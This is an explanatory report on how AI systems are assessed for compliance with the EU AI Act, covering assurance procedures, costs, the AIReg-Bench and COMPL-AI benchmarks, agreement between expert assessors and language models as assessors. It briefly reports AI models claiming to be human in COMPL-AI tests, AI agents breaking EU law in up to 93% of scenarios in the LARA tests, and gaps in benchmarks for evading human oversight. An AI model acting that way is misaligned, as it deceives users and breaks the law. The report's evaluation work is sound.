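In 2026, Kim and colleagues tried their assurance procedure on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They used a matrix of responsibilities to decide whom to interview about what, and rated each system against a table of good practices. They report that the procedure worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. But they ran these trials themselves, and the six outside experts they interviewed could judge only how usable and effective the procedure seemed. Kim and colleagues call their evidence early and say larger and longer studies are needed.

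Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) have developed a more technical scheme with the certification company CertX. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe drawing on 38 standards, laws and guidance documents to write objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". One objective is to define metrics for the system's performance. To meet it, the applicant chooses metrics for each main task, states the performance it expects on training and test data, and justifies its choice.

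The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance, of which 105 are for reliability and only six are for safety. It did not yet cover data governance, fairness or privacy, so the CV firm could not use it to assess its largest risks. Forster and colleagues tested their methods on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites. They say these trials demonstrate the scheme's effectiveness, but they don't report how either system performed or whether it met the objectives.

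### Time and cost

The published times for manual assessments range from less than a day to more than a year, largely because they cover different amounts of work:

| Exercise | Time | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| St. Gallen, for each application | About 45 minutes with the provider, then about three pages of writing | Risk class, main gaps, recommendations |
| Bhaladhare's library | Two to three hours, by design | Scoring 30 security controls |
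| Ethics audits studied by Schiff and colleagues | A few weeks to more than a year | A whole audit, including waiting for staff and evidence |

The first row doesn't include Synergy4AI's six months of preparation. A team that regularly assesses products could spread that time over many assessments, but a company assessing its only AI system could not.

Cost figures are forecasts, and the most quoted ones date from 2021. In its impact assessment for the draft Act, the European Commission used the example of a high-risk system worth about €170,000. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. At €3,000 a day, €7,500 would pay for two and a half days of verification.

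A much higher figure, 17% of the cost of a system, comes from a supporting study for the Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The study estimated that meeting five requirements, including human oversight and accuracy, would cost about €29,000 for the same €170,000 system. This assumes that the firm does none of the necessary work already. The 17% is also not the price of an assessment, because it covers meeting the requirements, not checking that the firm has met them.

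Two and a half days might be enough to assess the CV tool if its technical documentation were complete. The assessor could read the file, interview a few staff and rerun an important test. If the assessor found too few Polish CVs in the data, the firm would have to collect more and retrain the tool, which could take months. This extra work would count as a cost of compliance, although the firm might not discover the need for it until the assessment.

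The Standards Council of Canada found that medium-sized and large companies with mature procedures can still need significant effort to review their documents and prove compliance. At ATB, many of the controls involved several teams, and the project had to compete with their other priorities. The Standards Council does not report the total hours or cost.

Firms can save some of this effort by reusing work they already do under the GDPR. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that both laws require risk assessments, data governance, records and clear responsibilities, and recommend adding the AI Act to existing procedures and training. They also warn that smaller firms may not be able to afford the experts needed to assess effects on fundamental rights.

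Starting early can also save money. Lorenz Wellhausen, co-founder of the robot maker Swiss-Mile, told Vörös and Boucher that the St. Gallen assessments had given his company useful advice without its having to pay a consultant. He had learned that many of the Act's requirements are impossible to meet without logging and monitoring, and his company could still account for this while developing its robot. Dinneen and colleagues note that adding these functions to a finished product may take great effort.

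## How do expert interviews and manual protocols shape the design of benchmarks?

A benchmark can test either the assessor who judges compliance or the AI system being assessed. An assessor benchmark pairs descriptions of AI systems with experts' judgements of whether those systems comply. The assessor, usually a language model, judges each system from its description, and the score measures how closely its judgements match the experts'. A system benchmark contains inputs for the AI system, such as questions for a chatbot, and the score depends on the system's output.

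Suppose the CV firm builds its tool on a language model. An assessor benchmark could show whether that model is useful for reviewing the firm's Annex IV file, but a system benchmark would be needed to show whether the model ranks men above equally qualified women.

Researchers who build an assessor benchmark need to know what assessors read and what a realistic breach looks like, and they can learn a lot about both from interviews. Those who build a system benchmark have to turn legal duties into things that someone can check, as capAI does.

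### AIReg-Bench

Marino and colleagues released the assessor benchmark AIReg-Bench in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It consists of 120 excerpts from technical documentation, each about an invented high-risk system. The excerpts are invented too, because companies publish almost no such documentation and paying experts to write it would have cost too much.

Their interviews with six compliance experts shaped the form of the documents, while the scope of the test came from elsewhere:

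| Design choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation is the only evidence | Interviewed assessors gave it the most weight |
| Each system has one document | Some of the six said that companies may merge their materials into one |
| The contents follow Annex IV and Chapter III, Section 2 | Many of the six found the Act's provisions on documentation among the clearest guidance |
| All the systems are high-risk | Legal commentators see these requirements as central to the Act, and other providers have less reason to write detailed files |
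| Each excerpt covers one article | The researchers wanted to test close analysis of a specific duty |

Marino and colleagues also consulted written protocols, including capAI, the PIO model and the paper on careAI, but they don't link any feature of the benchmark to a particular protocol. The benchmark most closely resembles the protocols in its instructions for inventing a breach.

### How a language model wrote the excerpts

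OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, wrote the excerpts in three stages, starting with system overviews. Given an intended use from the Act's high-risk list, it described four systems, specifying each one's name, type of machine learning, purpose, provider and the people affected. One was SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, which predicts hazards on city roads for traffic control centres.

The next step was the compliance profile, a short statement of whether and how a system breaches one article. For a breach, the model quoted a phrase from the article, wrote the detailed standard that experts would use to check it, described how the system falls short of that standard, and explained why this breaks the rule. An assessor using capAI gets from a duty to a finding in much the same way. In AIReg-Bench, however, a language model supplied the standard, although many companies say they don't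 know what standard an assessor will apply.

According to SafeRoute's Article 10 profile, most of the system's training data came from wealthy city districts. As a result, it underestimates danger in outlying areas and gives warnings there too late.

In the third stage, the model wrote the documentation from the provider's point of view. It had to invent realistic evidence and convey the breach through facts, without commenting on the law. In the SafeRoute excerpt, fewer than 12% of the recorded incidents came from outlying areas, which have about 35% of the road network, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. An assessor would also need to know how much traffic those roads carry, since quiet roads have fewer accidents.

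Marino and colleagues first tried much shorter instructions, which produced obvious and superficial breaches. Some of the legal experts who later judged the excerpts helped them improve the instructions.

The finished set covers Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15 across eight uses: road traffic safety, gas supply, assessment of students, exam monitoring, recruitment, dismissal, emergency dispatch and credit scoring. Each use has 15 excerpts, for a total of 120. That makes three per article for each use if they are spread evenly.

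Article 13, on instructions for deployers, is not among the five. SafeRoute's provider responds to the gap in the data partly by warning users about it, so a full assessment would examine the warning under Article 13 as well as the data under Article 10.

### Why a third of the excerpts aim at compliance

Marino and colleagues steered one third of the excerpts towards compliance and two thirds towards a breach. They wanted a varied set because a test-taker could do well on a set of only breaches by rejecting everything. Legal experts scored each excerpt for compliance from 1 to 5 without seeing its profile. The median of their scores serves as the correct answer, regardless of how the excerpt was steered.

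Nobody knows what share of real systems will violate the Act, and that share affects how useful an automated assessor would be. Suppose a model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant systems. If the 120 excerpts all turned out as steered, 80 would contain violations and 40 would be compliant. The model would flag 72 of the violations and four of the compliant systems, so 95% of its warnings would be correct. If only 12 of 120 real systems violated the Act, the same model would catch about 11 and wrongly flag about 11 compliant ones, so half of its warnings would be false alarms.

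### Whether the excerpts are plausible

Three legal experts also rated the plausibility of each excerpt from 1 to 5, based on whether it was credible, logically consistent and like something a large company in Europe might give its assessor. The median rating was 4.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings (out of 360) | 4 | 30 | 50 | 122 | 154 |

Recruitment and traffic safety did worst, with 29 of 45 ratings at 4 or 5. Exam monitoring did best, with 41 of 45.

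These are good results for documents written by a cheap model, but an excerpt can look right to a lawyer and still differ from a real file. The experts had no published AI Act files to compare the excerpts with. The six experts were three law graduates, two qualified lawyers and a law student, so they could judge the legal structure better than the engineering. Some had also helped improve the instructions, so they were partly rating their own work.

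The three ratings for SafeRoute were 2, 3 and 5. The expert who gave it a 5 liked that its headings followed the legislation, which made it easier to assess. The expert who gave it a 2 noticed that the excerpt had figures for the bias but none for the measures against it, and wrote, "It felt intentional". A real provider might well leave out such figures on purpose, so the omission that made the excerpt less plausible to this expert could equally have made it more realistic.

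The excerpts are probably also too candid. SafeRoute's provider openly records that it favoured data from wealthy districts, because the language model was instructed to show the breach. A provider that wanted to pass might describe the same dataset only as "3.2 million incidents from 25 districts". Marino and colleagues recognise the need for real documents and ask companies to publish anonymised ones.

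### What the benchmark loses without dialogue, code and interviews

In a real assessment, the expert who found no figures on SafeRoute's countermeasures could have asked for them. AIReg-Bench replaces that dialogue with a single reading of one document. A low score can therefore mean either that the system breaks the law or that the provider left information out of the document, and the test-taker cannot find out which.

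Without code or staff interviews, a test-taker also can't compare the file with the system. The instructions for inventing breaches ruled out lies and missing details in the documentation, so every excerpt is supposed to be an honest account of a system that may or may not comply. This makes the experts' task clearer, but it removes the third task in Annex VI, checking the file against the development process. An assessor with a perfect score on AIReg-Bench might still miss the CV firm's error about when it removed graduation dates.

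Marino and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks include dialogue. Researchers could, for example, hold back the commit records until the test-taker asks for them, then score the test-taker's questions as well as the conclusion. Such a benchmark would take more work to build, because someone would have to write consistent records, code and interview answers for every invented system.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a slightly more interactive benchmark. It tests whether an AI assistant can answer questions about the AI Act accurately and concisely, cite the right provisions and respond reliably when someone challenges its answer. These skills are useful for helping an assessor, but an assistant could know the Act well and still misjudge a particular system. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) offers another open dataset for testing language systems that help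 with compliance.

AIReg-Bench will also become outdated. Marino and colleagues call it a snapshot of September 2025, when the experts had no court rulings or harmonised standards to follow. If a later standard sets a specific test for representative data, experts may have to rescore the excerpts on Article 10.

### COMPL-AI: from a legal duty to a test

The first assessments of language models against the Act were manual. Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023) graded ten providers on 12 requirements in the draft. The researchers used their own expertise to write a five-point scale for each requirement. Many of the requirements were about what providers disclose, such as their training data.

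Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, built on that work with a system benchmark for language models. They started from six ethical principles in Recital 27 of the Act, including transparency and human oversight. They grouped the relevant articles under each principle and restated them as technical requirements in terms that machine learning researchers already use. To measure these requirements, they chose existing benchmarks and wrote some new tests.

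The articles include rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products. A label on each technical requirement shows which rules it comes from. The tests cover only the model, without the product around it.

The requirement to disclose that a user is dealing with AI shows how this works:

1. The principle of transparency includes making people aware that they are interacting with an AI system.
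2. Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed of this.
3. Guldimann and colleagues turn this into a requirement that the model denies being human.
4. They test it with 74 invented scenarios containing yes/no questions, some of them deliberately misleading. The model must answer no each time.
5. The score is the share of correct answers.

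Of the 12 models tested, all now long out of date, Claude 3 Opus scored 1.00 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.97. Yi-34B scored 0.36, which means it gave the right answer in about 27 of the 74 scenarios.

Anyone can repeat this test, but it measures something different from the legal duty. A chatbot could display a clear notice on every screen and satisfy Article 50(1) even if its model sometimes claimed to be human. Users who never asked whether they were talking to an AI could remain uninformed even if the chatbot passed all 74 scenarios. An assessor would have to look at the product's interface, which the test doesn't cover.

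The translation of Article 10 into a benchmark loses more of the requirement. COMPL-AI checks whether training data are suitable by measuring the toxicity of the sentences and the sentiment of words around terms for sensitive groups. Neither measure would reveal that only 1% of the CV firm's applications are in Polish. Guldimann and colleagues also could not apply these measures to the 12 models, because they had no access to the training data.

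Other requirements have no usable test:

- Human oversight produces no technical requirement at all, because it concerns how people use a whole system.
- Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure whether a model's output can be explained, or whether its results can easily be corrected or reversed.
- Every model scored 1 on protecting personal data, because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them.
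- Every model scored 0 on marking its text as machine-generated, because none came with a built-in watermark.

COMPL-AI takes a simple average of the available scores, on the grounds that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. As with careAI's weighted score, this lets a strong result make up for a failure. GPT-4 Turbo has the highest overall score, 0.84, despite scoring 0 for watermarking. Guldimann and colleagues say the scores can't be converted into a verdict on compliance until there are concrete standards. They still conclude that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because the providers disclosed too little about training. Like the Stanford team, they could reach that conclusion by reading what companies had published.

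ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's project page, *COMPL-AI*, describes an unfinished update to the framework, with harder benchmarks and new software for running them. The new version scores some of the old tests differently, so its developers warn against comparing results across versions. An assessor who receives a COMPL-AI score should therefore ask which version produced it. The updated list has nine benchmarks for general capabilities, only one for disclosing that the user is dealing with AI, and none yet for privacy or copyright.

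### Which risks the benchmarks leave out

A system benchmark assembled from existing tests will have the same gaps as those tests. In 2025, researchers measured these gaps for the most capable general-purpose models, using the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to the Act's rules for such models. The Code names four systemic risks and lists capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to them, such as skill at hacking or a tendency to break the law.

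The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify all 194,955 questions in six widely used benchmarks against 13 capabilities and nine tendencies from the Code. Human experts had first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. Cohen's kappa is read in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha.

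On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to state falsehoods as fact. Another 31.2% tested unreliable performance, and a question could count under both headings. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The researchers then decided which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each systemic risk:

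| Systemic risk | Questions | Share of all questions | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on the ability to help with such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on the ability to carry out attacks |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

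The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because it consists mostly of questions on hallucination and bias, and getting a fact wrong in an exam is not manipulation. The figure for loss of control is also too high. Of its 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment with human intentions, but most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, which a model could answer correctly however it behaves.

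The choice of benchmarks explains much of the result. One of the six, a collection of exam questions called MMLU, supplies 115,700 of the total, although its actual test has only about 14,000. Most of the others cover common sense, reasoning, social bias or popular misconceptions. Specialised tests of hacking and AI research skills already existed in 2025, but the researchers did not include them. Their count therefore shows that a provider cannot cover the Code's risks with these six benchmarks, but suitable tests may exist elsewhere.

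The counts for rare subjects are also less certain than the kappa values suggest. If only 17 questions in almost 195,000 concern a capability, a sample of 597 may include none of them, so the experts' labels can't show how well the model recognises such questions. The researchers also used their own judgement to link the tendencies to the four risks, because the Code does not provide a link. An assessor who uses such a mapping should check it as they would a crosswalk from the AI RMF to the Act.

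Newer system benchmarks give models tasks to carry out instead of exam questions. Aithos, a non-profit in Amsterdam, developed LARA to test how AI agents behave in realistic tasks that could trigger duties under EU law. Willing (2026) reported in *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios* that leading models routinely failed. The 93% is the worst result, and Aithos chose the scenarios because they raise legal problems, so it is not an estimate of how often agents break the law in ordinary use. The scenarios may be more useful to an assessor than the percentage, because the assessor can adapt them to the product and run them on the version for sale.

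## How far do expert assessors agree with one another?

The correct answers in AIReg-Bench come from legal experts, so the benchmark is reliable only to the extent that they agree. Agreement also matters in real assessments. Under internal control, the CV firm needs only one assessor, so it may never find out whether a second would have reached a different conclusion.

### How the experts scored the excerpts

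The six legal experts who judged the 120 excerpts for Marino and colleagues all listed regulation as a specialisation, but only two were qualified attorneys and none was a practising conformity assessor. Very few specialists in the AI Act were willing and able to take on so much work, so the researchers accepted experts with more general legal training.

The six assessors attended a training session on the Act and were instructed to study it for another hour. Three of them then independently scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high) and explained each score in up to 750 characters. They could look up technical terms and read legal commentaries but not use language models. The instructions allowed an average of 20 minutes per excerpt, or about 120 hours for all 360 scores.

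The experts could also mark an excerpt as difficult to assess, but they seldom did, even though they often disagreed. An assessor who finds a case easy therefore can't assume that a colleague would decide it the same way.

### How Krippendorff's alpha works

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of identical scores. On a five-point scale this is crude, because a 4 and a 5 count as a mismatch just like a 1 and a 5, and because some scores will match by chance. Marino and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

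α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between scores for the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the scores were assigned to items at random. As before, perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0, but alpha can also fall below 0 when assessors disagree more than expected by chance.

Suppose two assessors score four parts of the CV firm's file:

| Part of the file | Assessor A | Assessor B | Squared difference |
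|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Logging | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Human oversight | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The average squared difference is Dₒ = 2/4 = 0.5. For Dₑ, we compare each of the eight scores with every other, regardless of part. These 28 pairs have an average squared difference of 5.57, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/5.57 ≈ 0.91.

Now suppose the firm improves its file, and the assessors' scores become 4 and 5, 5 and 5, 4 and 5, and 5 and 5. The assessors are as far apart as before, so Dₒ is still 0.5. But the eight scores are now so similar that Dₑ is only 0.429, and alpha drops to 1 − 0.5/0.429 ≈ −0.17. Alpha drops because the scores no longer vary enough to show whether the assessors can tell a good part of the file from a bad one, not because the assessors have become worse at their job.

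In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, five AI ethics experts rated 37 requirements that a software tool had derived from the Act for two real systems. At least 95% of their scores on each criterion were 4 or 5. Alpha for correctness was −0.13, even though pairs of experts agreed about 91% of the time on whether a requirement scored at least 4. The experts found no serious fault in the requirements, but their ratings can't be used to tell which requirements were better.

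Alpha also depends on how much weight near misses get. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, the same scores give an alpha of 0.743 if every mismatch counts equally, 0.815 if the scores are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if differences are squared, as above.

### What the experts' scores showed

The assessors' compliance scores in AIReg-Bench had an alpha of 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate agreement, too low to support strong conclusions. This is just below 0.67, the threshold for reliable agreement given in a university lecture, *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 10 IAA III* (2025). Marino and colleagues don't specify how they counted scores that were close but not identical, so the distance from any threshold is uncertain.

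The design of the benchmark probably raised alpha. The researchers deliberately mixed compliant systems with non-compliant ones, and the experts gave 111 fives and 141 ones and twos. This spread increases Dₑ, as in the first CV example. Firms that prepare carefully for an assessment might produce files that mostly deserve a 3 or a 4. On those files, the same experts could have a much lower alpha even if they disagreed no more than they did here.

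Marino and colleagues found that two of the six experts leaned strongly in opposite directions, by −0.917 and +0.600 points. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. The researchers kept both experts' scores to avoid excluding people after seeing the results. This was the right choice, because removing the most extreme scorers will usually improve agreement, and the strict expert may have read the law correctly.

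The strict expert and the lenient one differ by about one and a half points. If a typical expert gave the CV firm's file a 3, the strict one might give it a 2 and the lenient one a 4. In one of their analyses, Marino and colleagues count scores of 4 and 5 as compliant and anything lower as non-compliant, so the file would be compliant by the lenient expert's score but not by the strict one's.

Assessors disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15, where their scores had average standard deviations of 0.638 and 0.612. Scores of 3, 3 and 4 would have a standard deviation of 0.47, and scores of 2, 3 and 4 would have one of 0.82. Neither article sets a threshold for the data quality or accuracy it requires.

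*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) found a similar pattern when raters sorted the Act's high-risk requirements into three categories. Their overall agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that allows for chance. They agreed most about documentation duties and least about requirements aimed at AI-specific risks, which take more knowledge of the field to recognise. The raters were classifying requirements rather than assessing systems, but an assessor also has to understand a requirement before applying it.

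### One expert against two

The experts disagreed most about an excerpt on credit scoring and Article 9, which covers risk management. They gave it scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so the benchmark doesn't distinguish this excerpt from one that all three experts considered almost certainly compliant. Using the mean, 3.7, would distinguish the two, but it would wrongly suggest that the experts held a middling view.

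The median protects a result from one careless scorer, and a benchmark needs a single reference score for each excerpt. In a real assessment, though, the lone 1 could be the most valuable of the three scores. Marino and colleagues don't discuss why the scores split. According to their summary of common faults, which a language model compiled from the experts' comments, excerpts on Article 9 often neglected risks to vulnerable people. The expert who gave the 1 may have noticed such an omission that the other two missed, or may have misread the excerpt, and only the written reasons could show which.

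In Z-Inspection, a process in which a group of experts assesses one AI system, the experts hold a discussion when their scores differ by more than two points, according to *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*. That rule would require a discussion of the credit-scoring excerpt, but not of a case where the scores are close and the experts disagree about the law, as they did over SafeRoute.

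### The SafeRoute example

SafeRoute, a fictional traffic system, underestimates danger in outlying areas because most of its training data came from wealthy districts. Its provider explains that city authorities gave it access mainly to data from the centre. The provider had assumed that incidents there were representative of the rest of the city.

The provider then tried to correct the bias. Reweighting the data helped only partly, and synthetic data failed to capture suburban traffic. The provider finally added a warning to the system's instructions and recommended that cities use other tools in the outlying areas.

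The three experts scored compliance with Article 10 as follows:

| Score | Main reason | What this assessor might request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wealthy districts cannot reasonably stand for very different ones, and the countermeasures are generally inadequate | Data from the outlying areas |
| 3 | The provider acknowledges the bias but doesn't report what effect its countermeasures had | Error rates before and after the correction |
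| 3 | The provider has identified the gaps, but in practice it only warns the organisations that use the system | A measure that actually reduces the bias |

All three assessors saw the same defect, but they disagree about how much credit the provider should get for finding and disclosing it. The Act leaves this open. Article 10(2)(g) requires "appropriate" measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias, and under Article 10(3), whether data are representative depends on the system's intended purpose. On a lenient reading, a provider can comply by measuring the gap, warning users and limiting the intended purpose to the areas it has data for. On a strict reading, a warning doesn't count as mitigation, because people in the outlying areas still get their traffic alerts late.

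The expert who gave the 2 came close to the strict reading but decided against a 1 because Article 10 has few clear-cut requirements and the minimum for compliance was uncertain.

The excerpt also leaves out whether cities can use SafeRoute outside the centre of the metropolitan area, which could decide the matter. The provider limits the intended use to the centre, yet it warns about underestimated risks in the outlying areas, as if cities will use the system there too. If the system covers only the centre, its data may well be representative enough, just as the CV firm's data might be if it restricted its tool to applications in German. If any city can switch SafeRoute on for the suburbs, the restriction has no practical effect.

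Two experts gave the same score, 3, but had different objections and would give the provider different things to fix. The third expert also wrote that the system "does not fully comply" and still chose "moderate probability of compliance". If the scale is read literally, an expert who is confident of a breach should give a very low score. This expert seems to have scored how much of the article the system satisfied. Some of the disagreement in AIReg-Bench may therefore be about what the scale means rather than about the systems.

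With scores of 2, 3 and 3, SafeRoute produced less disagreement than the average excerpt on Article 10.

### Why assessors disagree, and what could help

The experts could know everything about SafeRoute's data and still disagree about whether a warning can count as mitigation, because the law is vague on this point. A harmonised standard, guidelines from the Commission or a court ruling could settle the question.

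Until then, assessors can at least split broad questions into narrower ones. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, recommend this for software that checks AI agents against rules. They think a person can judge from the record whether a response cites the regulation it applies, but that asking whether it complies with all relevant securities regulations is too broad. They also suggest checking a rule's preconditions separately, which helps distinguish a rule that doesn't apply from one that can't be decided because the record has too little information. Questions about whether data is representative would be harder to make this precise, because the right comparison depends on the product.

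Missing facts cause a different kind of disagreement, which a standard can't remove. The five experts in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* also judged the risk class of the two systems. All five called the CV-ranking system high-risk. The other system analyses medical scans and estimates body statistics from them. Three experts called it high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it and one couldn't tell. The paper's tool had based its own classification on the rule about biometric categorisation, and two of the experts commented that the documentation didn't support applying that rule. Talking to the developers might have resolved this, if they knew how people would use the system.

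*Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who classified AI systems under the EU AI Act, reports that "the system" can be hard to define when it is still in development or has several uses. The practitioners also struggled with overlapping laws such as the machinery regulation, and the study recommends clearer explanations of the legal definitions. In such cases, assessors need both better information about the system and better guidance.

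Assessors differ in strictness even when the law and the facts are clear. The effect was large in AIReg-Bench, where the ratio of observed to expected disagreement fell by more than a third, from 0.349 to 0.214, when the two most extreme of the six experts were excluded. This is only a rough estimate, because those two must also have disagreed with the others for reasons other than strictness.

Two experts' scores can differ because each consistently applies a different standard, rather than because either is careless. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study on a subject far from the AI Act, three experts rated an AI system's answers on mental health. One was generally stricter than another, and their scores differed most on whether the AI respected proper boundaries and gave suitable disclaimers. Of the 170 answers that the more lenient expert gave a 4 on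 this point, the stricter expert gave 163 a 2.

Assessors can narrow such a gap through calibration, in which they score the same few files, compare their reasons and agree on what each score means before they start work. The training session for AIReg-Bench did not prevent a gap of one and a half points, so teaching people the law is probably not enough. But if the group adopts the lenient assessor's standard during calibration, alpha goes up and more biased systems pass. The group therefore still needs an outside reference for how strict to be, and under the AI Act that has to come from standards, authorities and courts.

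### Agreement in other exercises

Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) provide the closest comparison with AIReg-Bench. For *PASTA*, they hired three licensed attorneys with six to ten years of practice to compare 18 sections of model cards with 18 articles from the AI Act and California's consumer privacy law, 324 pairs in all. The attorneys scored each pair from 0 to 5 on how relevant the section was to the article, and again on how far it departed from the article's requirements.

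Yang and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items rather than between the people scoring them. The correlation was 0.639 for relevance and 0.594 for violations, so more legal experience doesn't seem to guarantee close agreement. However, the attorneys took an average of 8.7 hours in total, or about a minute and a half per pair, and they might have agreed more if they had spent 20 minutes on each.

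Other researchers score what AI companies publish. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and its successor, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), check developers against 100 indicators of openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compares companies' public behaviour with their promises to the US government. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers scored reports on AI evaluations in seven categories.

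| Exercise | Scores compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AIReg-Bench (Marino and colleagues) | Three for each of 120 excerpts | Alpha 0.651 |
| PASTA, violations (Yang and colleagues) | Three for each of 324 pairs | Intraclass correlation 0.594 |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, reports at release | Two for each of 140 items | Alpha 0.75 |
| The same, later reports | Two for each of 250 items | Alpha 0.83 |
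| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Two for each of 1,000 items | 85.2% identical (kappa 0.67) |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Two for each of 1,300 items | 89.4% identical |
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Two for each of 480 items | 75.6% identical |

These percentages overstate agreement because they include matches that would occur by chance. In the 2023 index, where each indicator is either met or not met, the two scorers gave identical scores 85.2% of the time but would have matched about 55% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.67. If chance agreement were equally high in the White House exercise, its 75.6% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.46.

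The White House exercise also required more judgement. One of its indicators depends partly on whether a company gives its trust and safety team adequate resources. The 2023 index used narrower criteria, which its creators say reduced subjectivity. The comparison supports their claim, although even the index's kappa is hardly higher than the alpha for AIReg-Bench.

Narrow questions also have a drawback, since they can miss whether something is done well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' published plans for managing severe risks by checking whether they contain certain commitments. A company can score well for defining the level of capability at which it will act, even if it sets that level too high to catch a dangerous model. The scoring still required judgement, despite detailed checklists. An assessor of SafeRoute could likewise ask whether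 the file compares the data with the area's road network. Everyone would answer yes, but that wouldn't settle whether the data are good enough.

Two scorers can also agree because they lack the same information. For the 2025 index, the researchers settled their 138 disagreements by discussion and sent each company its initial scores. After the companies responded, the average score rose by 9.71 points out of 100, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

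## How much of the assessor's work can software do?

A language model can read a technical file in seconds, score it and explain the score in fluent legal prose. Marino and colleagues used AIReg-Bench to test whether these scores match legal experts' scores. They gave ten models the same 120 excerpts, system descriptions and articles of the AI Act that the experts had received, with very similar instructions and the same five-point scale. Unlike the experts, the models could not look anything up. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

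### How closely the models matched the experts

The measure of agreement was quadratically weighted kappa. Like alpha, it allows for chance. It squares each difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of excerpts that the model scored i and the experts scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, which is the product of the proportion of the model's scores that are i and the proportion of the experts' scores that are j.

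Suppose a model scores four parts of the CV firm's file 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the experts score them 2, 2, 5 and 5. The average squared difference is 0.5. If each of the model's scores is paired with each of the experts' scores, the average squared difference is 5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.90. If every mismatch counted equally, kappa would be only 0.33, because half the scores differ. A high weighted kappa means large differences are rare, although small ones may be common.

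For each excerpt, Marino and colleagues compared the model's score with the median of three experts' scores:

| Model | Weighted kappa | Excerpts scored above the median | Excerpts scored below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
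| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median exactly on 72 of the 120 excerpts and came within one point on all but seven.

Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, which matters a great deal in an assessment. o3 mini scored 65 excerpts above the median and only two below it, despite instructions to give "rigorous but fair" scores. If a model is too strict with the CV firm's file, someone will probably reread it and correct the mistake, but nobody has a reason to reread a file that passed, so a model that is too lenient may let an unlawful tool go on sale.

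Asking GPT-4o for harsher scores reduced its average overscoring from 0.46 points to 0.13, but did not make it better at telling good excerpts from bad ones. Its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722.

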